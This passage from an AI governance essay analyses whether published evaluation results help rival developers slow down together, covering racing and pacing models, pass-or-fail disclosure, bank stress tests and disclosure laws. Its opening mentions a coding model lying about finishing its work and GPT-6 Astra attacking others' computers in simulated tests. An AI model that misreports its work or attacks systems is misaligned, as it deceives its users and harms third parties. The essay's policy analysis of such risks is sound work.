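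Even fully informed customers will pay only to avoid harm to themselves. A firm that relies on an AI model for programming loses money if the model lies about finishing its work. But if the model attacks someone else's computers, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations, the victim may suffer most of the harm. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Making developers legally liable could change this, but only if it increases the total that developers and their customers pay for accidents. If the law only moves existing costs from customers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and neither side changes its safety spending. Liability for harm that neither side currently pays for can increase safety training. But if training does little to prevent that harm, the added costs mainly make the business less profitable, and both sides may spend less on safety.

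## Can published results help rival developers slow down together?

A developer that slows down alone may be overtaken by a rival. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined. To coordinate one, each developer would need to know how dangerous the next models are and whether the others are actually slowing down. Published results can help with both, but they can also show a developer that a rival is close behind, which is a reason to speed up. Economists have modelled these effects in detail, but there is little evidence so far that a published result has made a rival change its plans.

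### When published scores make a race more dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made a case against openness in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability after subtracting its safety effort wins. They found that the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

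Suppose two developers each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and any other outcome is worth 0. If neither knows its own or the other's capability, each does best to choose a safety level of 0.5 when the other does the same, which makes the chance of disaster 50%.

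Now suppose an evaluator publishes the two capabilities, 0.7 and 0.6. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.5, the other developer could win with a safety level just below 0.4. The leader can be sure of winning only if it cuts its safety level to 0.1, the size of its lead, which makes the chance of disaster 90%. A lead of 0.8 would allow a safety level of 0.8. But two random capabilities differ by only a third on average, so publishing them raises the average chance of disaster to 67%.

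Real developers usually have a good idea of their own capability. If each developer in the example knew only its own, it would choose a safety level of half that capability, and the average chance of disaster would be 67% before anything was published. Publishing both capabilities would make close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer, but the average would stay the same. If each developer also valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, publication would lower the average from 56% to 42%. In this example, then, publication raises the average chance of disaster only if developers would otherwise know little about even their own capability.

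Publishing the research itself, not just the scores, could remove developers' reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not estimates of the real risk.

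In Gan's account, developers race because each wants to arrive first and bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's models, so each would bear all the danger it added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because it comes late, leaves some research private and also reaches foreign rivals. A benchmark score shows how far ahead a rival is without helping anyone catch up, so we should not expect it to have the same effect.

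### How far rivals go when each can see the other stop

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so none can slow down and see whether a rival does the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck already, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. After stopping, a firm still earns from what it has built, but it earns less if its rival continues.

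Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops. Continuing a little longer raises a firm's profits by some percentage but exposes it to the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh find the upper limit on how far the firms go by asking when a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would advance no further. This assumption is optimistic, because a rival that keeps advancing takes some of the firm's profits. Once the hazard outweighs the gain even on this assumption, neither firm goes further, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. The lower limit, which Fudenberg and Koh call the monopoly benchmark, is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

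In one of their examples, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 80% a year. The hazard after *t* years is 0.2 × e^(0.4t) per year. The two rates are equal when:

t = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5 years

A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9 years, because it would already hold most of the market and have less left to win. In this example, the race therefore always ends after 1.9 to 3.5 years. If a published result convinced both firms that the hazard was twice as high at every stage, those limits would fall to about 0.9 and 1.7 years.

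### When news of a stop arrives late

A developer could announce a halt and keep training in private, so its rivals would need time to confirm that it had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this time as a random delay. Until the rival confirms the halt, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger from the rival's work.

Suppose a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's development lowers them at 25%. If the race continues, the hazard rate is 100% a year, so disaster strikes after one year on average. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year. For each dollar of current annual profit, stopping together is worth $10 to a firm and racing forever is worth $1.18. If only one firm ever stops, that firm gets $0.74.

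Even with so much to gain from stopping together, both firms may race until disaster strikes if news travels slowly enough. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, *b* the rate at which its rival's development lowers them, *h* the hazard and *r* the discount rate. Neither firm gains by stopping first if the average delay is longer than:

(h − a + b) / (r × a) = 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 years

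A developer seems unlikely to hide a halt for 15 years, so slow news alone would not keep the race going in this example. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop, but they go past the limit that would apply if each could see the other, because each would rather stop second and waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay.

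### Why faster news can first hurt and then help

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm's estimate that its rival is not like this "perceived rationality", or trust. In the same example with an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

- If trust is below about 9%, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.
- If trust is between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together at once or race forever. Either pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by departing from it alone.
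- If trust is above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the rival seems likely to hold out. At 50% trust, the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. With a smaller gain, the firms would need more trust.

Faster news does not necessarily help at every level of trust, because it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until its rival has clearly stopped. The table shows what each plan is worth to a firm with 8.3% trust, per dollar of current annual profit. In the third column, a rival willing to stop does so at once. In the fourth, it stops only when it hears the news.

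| Average delay | Stop together at once | Keep racing until the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | $1.51 | $1.45 | $0.88 | $1.18 |
| 12 months | $1.51 | $1.65 | $1.07 | $1.18 |
| 6 months | $1.51 | $1.75 | $1.20 | $1.18 |

With a delay of 40 months, stopping together can work, because a firm that waits for proof loses more than it gains. With a delay of 12 months, waiting is better, and because neither firm has a reason to stop first, the race never ends. With a delay of six months, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever, so there is some chance that the firms will stop.

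That chance may still be small. With 8.3% trust and a six-month delay, the paper's upper bound on the probability that two willing firms race forever is 90%. Raising trust to 30% would lower the bound to 4%. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) also concludes from the paper that avoiding disaster depends on being able to trust other firms. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to earn this trust.

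### When developers can pause and start again

Few developers would treat a pause as permanent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Capability work has a top speed of 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster is possible only while the most capable model is ahead of safety, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. Firms that race always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind catches up, and once both are level with safety they advance together at speed *g*. If the firms start too far ahead of safety, they may do better to keep racing.

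As before, *a* and *b* are the effects on a firm's profits of its own and its rival's capability. When both firms race, each one's profits grow at a rate of *a* − *b*, but each also faces the hazard. When both pace, profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) and there is no hazard. Pacing is therefore at least as good for both if:

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

If the hazard is above a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*, a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival never did. It can slow to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, giving up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*a* to avoid the hazard during that time. Racing forever is therefore no longer an equilibrium above this cutoff.

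If *g* is 0.5, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.04, the cutoffs are 3% and 5% a year. The firms race if the hazard is below 3%. Between 3% and 5%, either racing or pacing can last, and above 5% only pacing can. If the hazard grows as capability moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the safety boundary as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

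Suppose both firms think the hazard is 2%, then raise their estimate to 4% after reading a published evaluation. Pacing becomes possible, but each firm will pace only if it expects the other to do so. The model also assumes that the hazard is common knowledge. A public result can help make it so, but private tests cannot, even if both firms get the same result.

Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 1.2% and 2% a year. Larger profits from capability make pacing harder to sustain. If *a* and *b* were both ten times as high, the cutoffs for *g* = 0.5 would be 30% and 50% a year, and a warning would have to be far more alarming to slow any firm down.

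### Models that rivals cannot see

A developer's best model may exist for months before outsiders know about it. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed lag during which a firm's new capability is hidden and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead, which it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last when *g* = 0.5, *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.04 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

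| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | None |
| 3.1% | 9 months |
| 3.5% | 4.0 years |
| 4% | 9.3 years |
| 4.5% | 18.3 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

With these numbers, a six-month lag would rule out pacing only if the hazard were barely above 3% a year. But AI developers' profits may change much faster. If every rate in the example, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the lags would be one-tenth as long. Pacing would then still be possible with a lag of up to about 11 months at a hazard of 40% a year, or about five months at 35%.

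Between the two cutoffs, the lag decides whether pacing is possible, but only if the hazard stays below the upper cutoff however far capability gets ahead of safety. A constant hazard meets this condition. If the hazard keeps rising, the effective hazard could be 4% while the actual hazard eventually exceeds 5%, and the proposition does not cover that case. Revealing internal capabilities can make pacing possible, but racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, so the firms still need a reason to expect each other to pace.

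Shorter lags never make pacing harder in this model, although faster news could prolong the race in *Racing to Ruin*. The results differ because the firms in this model start out pacing and watch each other for cheating, while those in *Racing to Ruin* are already racing and each wants proof that the other has stopped. Quick disclosure may therefore be better at protecting an agreement to slow down than at starting one.

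### Warnings that a rival may not believe

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms agree about the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, drops this assumption. Two developers each have a private system that warns of danger. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

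The model has what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which developers wait for the risk to get too high before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose each of two developers would start the project at a 10% risk if it were sure the other would too, but only at a 40% risk if it had to act alone. A convincing warning that the risk is 30% could then leave both waiting.

A developer might try to overcome this by sharing only its most alarming evidence. According to the paper, such selective disclosure can undermine trust in shared evidence. For example, suppose a rival starts with a 20% estimate that a type of model is dangerous. A test raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An alarm from a single, honestly reported test raises the rival's estimate to 67%. But if the rival believes the developer ran five independent tests and would share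 an alarm from any of them, the same alarm raises its estimate to only 38%. If the rival acts only when its estimate is above 50%, it won't act on the warning, even if the models are dangerous.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. In the example, an alarm from a single test run by the rival would raise the rival's estimate from 38% to 83%. Verification is harder for a developer that is far behind, because it may not yet have a model in which the danger appears.

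### Does a shared danger deter anyone?

Even a warning that everyone believes might not slow the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect the decision if everyone bears it, whoever causes it. Suppose the first developer to deploy a system gains 100 if all goes well, the second gains nothing, and each loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, deploying first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 300 = −230, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −300, so deploying first is better. If a warning raises the chance to 60%, the values fall to −560 and −600, and deploying first is still better.

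Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region widens as the damage from a catastrophe grows. He concludes that even "warning shots", meaning real but limited disasters, would not stop the race as long as the winner takes everything. A published test result is weaker evidence than a disaster, so if Tan is right, it is unlikely to stop the race either.

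The calculation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0, and a developer facing a loss of 230 from deploying would not deploy. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can last if the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they model the period before a race begins, whereas he assumes that it is already under way. So they disagree mainly about whether one developer's restraint can still influence another. Tan proposes changing the incentives directly, by making developers liable for catastrophes or making the winner share the prize.

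### A plan for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a way to connect evaluation results to a joint response in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
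4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, each developer knows in advance what should happen after a failed test, so a result can change what it expects its rivals to do as well as what it knows about the danger. If all developers use the same tests, rivals can also check a warning on their own models. Notification alone does not show whether the others have paused, so in one version of the plan all the developers share an auditor. Other versions rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, or a legal duty to pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement between competitors could conflict with competition law.

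Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a sector-wide early warning system that would look for risks building up at several developers at once. A warning would trigger responses the developers had committed to beforehand. These commitments could help with the hysteresis trap, because a developer could no longer raise its threshold for action once the warning had arrived.

### What developers have disclosed to support pacing

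In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing AI development, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support. Anthropic then published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research is led by its model Claude. Its September post on the pace of AI development put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The index gives outsiders some idea of how fast research may be speeding up inside the company, long before it releases a new model. But Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and rivals cannot tell from the index how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are.

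Amodei also proposed embedding outside evaluators within developers, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Fudenberg and Koh note that such evaluators could shorten or remove the lag between developing a capability and revealing it, which is the problem in their model of hidden capabilities. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment, so a rival did respond, but by promising more openness rather than a slower pace.

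OpenAI made its own disclosure on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki 2026). The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 to 47%.

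*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more major capabilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

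In the models' terms, the scores could reveal hidden progress before a product launch, and with a common limit each developer would know where to expect the others to stop. The disclosure might also build trust, because OpenAI gave up some secrecy to make it. Pachocki acknowledges that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting this. He also quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently. Still, a developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to choose a limit that suits its own position.

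The scores are also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, they score 0.76 and 0.63, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. However, OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, so a rival could not run the same test unless OpenAI shared the text. Pachocki also admits that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, according to *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

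Two days after the post, The Vanguard USA noted that neither the post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing to the proposal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no figures from other developers are available. It is too early to conclude that rivals have refused, since a developer would need time to decide on a limit that could affect its largest training runs.

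The earlier calls for pacing did not visibly slow releases. By 17 November, Willison (2026) was comparing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on his weblog. But a product launch can follow months of work, so new releases do not show that developers kept training at the same speed. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but Gan points out that it provides for safety audits and sets no limit on speed. In his model, the accord leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

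American developers would also have to consider rivals abroad. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, disclosures among American developers would leave out the rival that matters most. Even if Chinese developers were willing to pause, they would need to show this in a way that American developers could check.

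To find out whether publishing evaluation results changes anyone's pace, researchers would need comparable measurements from several developers before and after one of them publishes. If a rival's progress slowed more than its earlier trend would suggest, the publication might be the cause, but researchers would also have to rule out a chip shortage, a failed training run or a safety incident at the rival. A dated public commitment by the rival to slow down, citing the result that prompted it, would be stronger evidence.

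## Who should see the results, in what form and when?

Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores for everyone to read. He could instead have given them only to a regulator, or said only that OpenAI was below a limit. Evaluators can likewise publish everything, announce only a pass or fail, report only to the government, or publish a summary and give officials a confidential annex.

### What each reader can work out

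Suppose an evaluator tests how well AI agents resist attacks. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 60. If the evaluator announces only that an agent passed, readers can't tell a score of 61 from a score of 99, and they would expect a score of 80 on average. For a bank that needs a score of at least 90, a pass raises the chance that the agent is good enough from 10% to only 25%, so the bank would still have to test the agent itself. The table compares what different readers can infer under each design.

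| Design | Investors | Deployers | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Whether the score beat their expectations | Whether the model meets their own standard | How far ahead or behind they are, and perhaps which methods worked |
| Public pass or fail | Whether the developer can sell to customers who insist on a pass | Whether the model meets the evaluator's standard, and that other customers know it too | Which side of the mark the model is on |
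| Government only | Little, unless officials delay or restrict the release | Little, unless officials can stop a release | Little, apart from the same clues |
| Public summary and confidential annex | The main risks and a rough score | Whether the model is worth a trial | The rough size of the gap, without the methods |

Even if only the government sees the results, customers can learn something about a model's safety from its release. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a government review stops 80% of those and none of the safe ones. If developers must submit every model, about 5% of the models that reach the market are dangerous. If they submit only half of their models, chosen at random, and customers cannot tell which half, 13% of the models on the market are dangerous. A developer that proves its model passed the review lowers customers' estimate of the chance that it is dangerous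 from 13% to 5%, without revealing a score.

### A pass mark that persuades everyone

A pass-or-fail result gives readers less information than a score, but it can be better at getting a group to act together. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a policymaker who wants people to invest. If an announcement could lead to either a good or a bad outcome, the policymaker assumes it will lead to the bad one.

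In a simplified example, 100 companies are each deciding whether to build on an AI agent. There is a 30% chance that the agent is weak and fails even if every company builds on it, a 30% chance that it is middling and succeeds only if at least 60 build, and a 40% chance that it is strong and succeeds however few build. Building costs a company $5 million and returns $10 million if the agent succeeds, so a company builds if it thinks the chance of success is above 50%.

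- If the evaluator publishes nothing, a company that expects the others to stay out puts the chance of success at 40%. All the companies may therefore stay out.
- If the evaluator publishes the agent's exact quality, every company builds on a strong agent. With a middling one, each company may stay out because it fears that the others will. The evaluator can count on joint success only 40% of the time.
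- If the evaluator passes both middling and strong agents without saying which is which, a company that hears of a pass puts the chance of a strong agent at 40/70, or 57%. It builds even if it expects nobody else to. Every company does the same, so middling agents succeed too, and the evaluator can count on success 70% of the time.

The pass works because it doesn't show whether the agent is middling or better. If the evaluator also disclosed the score, companies would recognise a middling agent and might stay out again.

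In the full model, people also have private evidence, so some are more optimistic than others. Inostroza and Pavan prove that the policymaker can always replace a disclosure policy with one that is at least as good and leads everyone to the same action. To do this, the policymaker works out what would happen in the worst case under the original policy and announces that outcome as well. If the policymaker announces that the investment would succeed, each person can rule out the cases in which investing would have lost money. Everyone becomes at least as willing to invest as before, and everyone knows this about the others. Some then invest because their own evidence is good enough, and others because they can rely on the first group. It matters that nobody can tell exactly why the others are investing, because this prevents them from all concluding that success depends on whether the others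 are bold enough to invest.

A pass-or-fail result is enough if people with better private evidence remain more optimistic than others whatever the policymaker announces. This holds when errors in private evidence are normally distributed, as in the threshold model.

Inostroza and Pavan also give an example in which a pass or fail is not enough. Applied to the AI agent, readiness is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and companies should build if the chance of success is above, say, 52%. If the evaluator passes every agent with readiness above 0, each company sees only a 50% chance that the agent would succeed if no other company built, so they may all decide not to build. But encouraging private evidence does not always become more common as readiness rises, and the evaluator can use this by also announcing whether readiness is close to 1 or far from it. If it is far from 1,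 companies with encouraging evidence see a 53% chance of success even if no others build, so they build. The rest can count on them, which raises their own estimate to at least 73%, so they build too. If readiness is close to 1, companies with discouraging evidence are more optimistic and build first. In both cases, every agent with readiness above 0 succeeds.

The best pass or fail rule may also pass some weak cases and fail some stronger ones. This can happen when the policymaker cares only about how often the investment succeeds, because such a rule makes it harder for people to realise together that they are looking at a middling case. A simple pass mark is best if, among other conditions, the policymaker's gain from success rises quickly enough with quality. A safety evaluator could hardly defend passing one model while failing a safer one, so it would need a simple pass mark even where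 the theory favours a different rule.

Every company in the simplified example makes money after a pass, so none is harmed by not seeing the score. But a model can hurt people who never chose to use it, and they might object to a pass mark that suits its customers. The theory also assumes the evaluator commits to its rule before seeing the result, which a developer that grades its own model may not do.

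### Telling some companies and not others

An evaluator could also tell some companies everything and the rest nothing. *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* (Miyashita and Ui, 2024) calls this targeted disclosure. The paper studies large groups of people with the same kind of payoffs, where the designer of the disclosure can send each person a different message. It finds that fully informing the right number of people is at least as good as any other way of sharing the information, including a public announcement.

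The earlier example of companies selling an AI bookkeeping service shows why. Their average profit from adjusting to demand was 1 when everyone knew demand exactly and 1.28 when each had only its own forecast. If a third of the companies know demand exactly and the others know nothing, the average rises to 1.33, the highest possible. The informed companies can expand when demand is high without all the others expanding too. But they earn 4 each from adjusting to demand, and the rest earn nothing from it.

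Sharing a safety result with only selected recipients would be hard to defend. A company that isn't warned may give a dangerous agent access to its customers' data, and those customers had no say in who received the warning. A fund that hears of a failed test early can sell its shares to people who don't know. For this reason, American rules stop listed companies from giving important news to selected investors first, but they do not cover independent evaluators. Whoever chooses the recipients can also favour friends. And because the result is not common knowledge, companies that receive it cannot count on others to respond.

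Early access is easier to justify when the recipients can protect everyone else. The software makers in Project Glasswing, for example, could fix flaws in programs that millions of people use.

### What happened when regulators published bank tests

Bank stress tests are the closest case to AI evaluations in which researchers have measured the effects of publishing results. Regulators estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left.

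Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found in a 2017 paper that banks' share prices moved more than usual, and investors traded more of the shares, when the Federal Reserve released its stress test results. The effects were larger for riskier banks and those with more debt. They measured the size of each abnormal return regardless of its direction, because good news for some banks and bad news for others can cancel out in an average. Researchers could use the same method to study how investors react to AI safety results.

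They also found no sign that the tests led private analysts to do less research. This is some evidence against the crowding out that Ui's model predicts, but a bank analyst may have more reasons to keep researching than a company that only wants to know whether an AI agent can handle its invoices.

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely worked out which banks were short of capital before the results of the first American bank stress test, in 2009. Investors had not known how large the shortfalls were, and shares fell further at banks whose shortfall was larger than expected. They would therefore have learned little from a simple pass or fail. Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti found that investors also responded to the European results of 2011, which they had not been able to predict.

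Several researchers who studied the American tests worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the tests. Their findings support publishing detailed results, but the researchers did not test whether a simple pass or fail would have prevented more panics. In 2009, regulators published estimated losses and capital needs for each of the 19 banks. Inostroza and Pavan consider a grade with some extra information broadly consistent with their theory.

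AI evaluations differ from these tests in ways that probably matter. All the banks faced the same scenario and received their results on the same day, so investors could compare the banks. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and publish the results at launch. Bank regulators can also inspect a bank's books and order it to raise capital, whereas an independent AI tester depends on the developer for access.

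The US Treasury was also ready to provide capital to banks that failed the 2009 stress test if private investors would not. Regulators could therefore report that ten banks needed about $75 billion more in total without leaving those banks to collapse. An AI developer that fails a safety test has no equivalent support. It can retrain the model or add safeguards, but it may lose customers to a rival in the meantime. An evaluator that announces a failure without a plan for what happens next could therefore harm a developer more than a bank regulator would harm a bank, which gives the developer more reason to avoid the test.

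### What the law requires

Some laws now set minimum disclosure requirements for large developers. The table gives the main duties under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, together with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get |
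|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report by the release date of each new model with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results | A summary of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
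| EU, under the code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework, a full report on each model by its release (or up to 15 business days later in some cases), and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

California's law is close to a public summary with a confidential annex. Developers may leave trade secrets and details that would threaten security out of what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they left out and why, as far as they safely can. The EU's code relies more on officials, so a customer in Europe may know less about a model than the EU's AI Office does.

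None of these laws creates a common test with a public pass mark. Developers write their own frameworks, and many leave themselves a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, based partly on practices in aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and few young industries would meet them. But if a developer announces that a model complies with such a framework, readers still don't know what standard the model had to meet.

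Vague frameworks also make the law harder to enforce. A developer that promised only to consider a pause, for example, can keep that promise by discussing one. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### The American framework that stayed secret

The US federal government has chosen to let only officials see the results. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a voluntary framework for these reviews by early August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or say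 who took part.

Sam Altman told Axios that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and that the process was "productive". OpenAI's customers therefore knew about the review, but not what standard Astra had to meet or whether it did.

On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis for the reviews. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the group's website, Allen (2026) argues that officials are choosing which products companies can release, and to whom, without outside oversight. This is one side's account, and the White House calls the process voluntary. Still, without seeing the rules, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat developers equally.

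The White House argued that some of the tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A spokesperson added that officials would not necessarily share unclassified material with everyone. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the framework itself is not classified, but that officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models it covers. If so, the government could publish the framework and keep the benchmark secret.

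The lawsuit has produced little so far. The government released 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything of interest. The two sides then reached an agreement on the documents, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had still declined to hand over key documents.

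A columnist in Semafor's *View* accepts that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and notes that car safety and new medicines are not tested in secret. But he argues that the government has little to hide, because it does not yet know how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the reviews are useful mainly for giving officials early warning of new cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. This is a reason to withhold some findings, but it does not explain why officials should also withhold the names of participating developers.

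The government's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also sharing less. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Customers cannot tell whether a missing report means that the centre ran no test, found no problem, or found one and withheld it.

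Staff at the centre now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Some critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Published results would make it easier to tell who is right, because outsiders could compare them with results from AISI and other testers.

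Developers that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones CNA lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

### What to keep back, and for how long

The usual reasons for secrecy are that results could help attackers, spoil future tests or reveal commercial secrets. Each reason applies to some parts of an evaluation more than others. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) published guidance on this, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, as part of a series by an international network of government testers. The guidance treats transparency as the default, but evaluators may need to withhold dangerous content, such as questions about making weapons,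 as well as details of successful attacks and test questions that developers could train on.

An evaluator can usually publish a score without revealing any of this. ISED also advises evaluators to explain how they made a secret dataset, and perhaps to include invented sample questions. They should disclose their ties to the developer and give a margin of error.

An evaluator can protect a test by publishing part of it and keeping the rest secret. Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 published questions and 70% on 100 secret ones of the same difficulty. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, so the developer has probably trained on the published questions or similar ones. The guidance doesn't specify how much to keep secret, but warns that it may have to be a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate new training data. The American standards agency NIST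 launched a testing programme in July that uses withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

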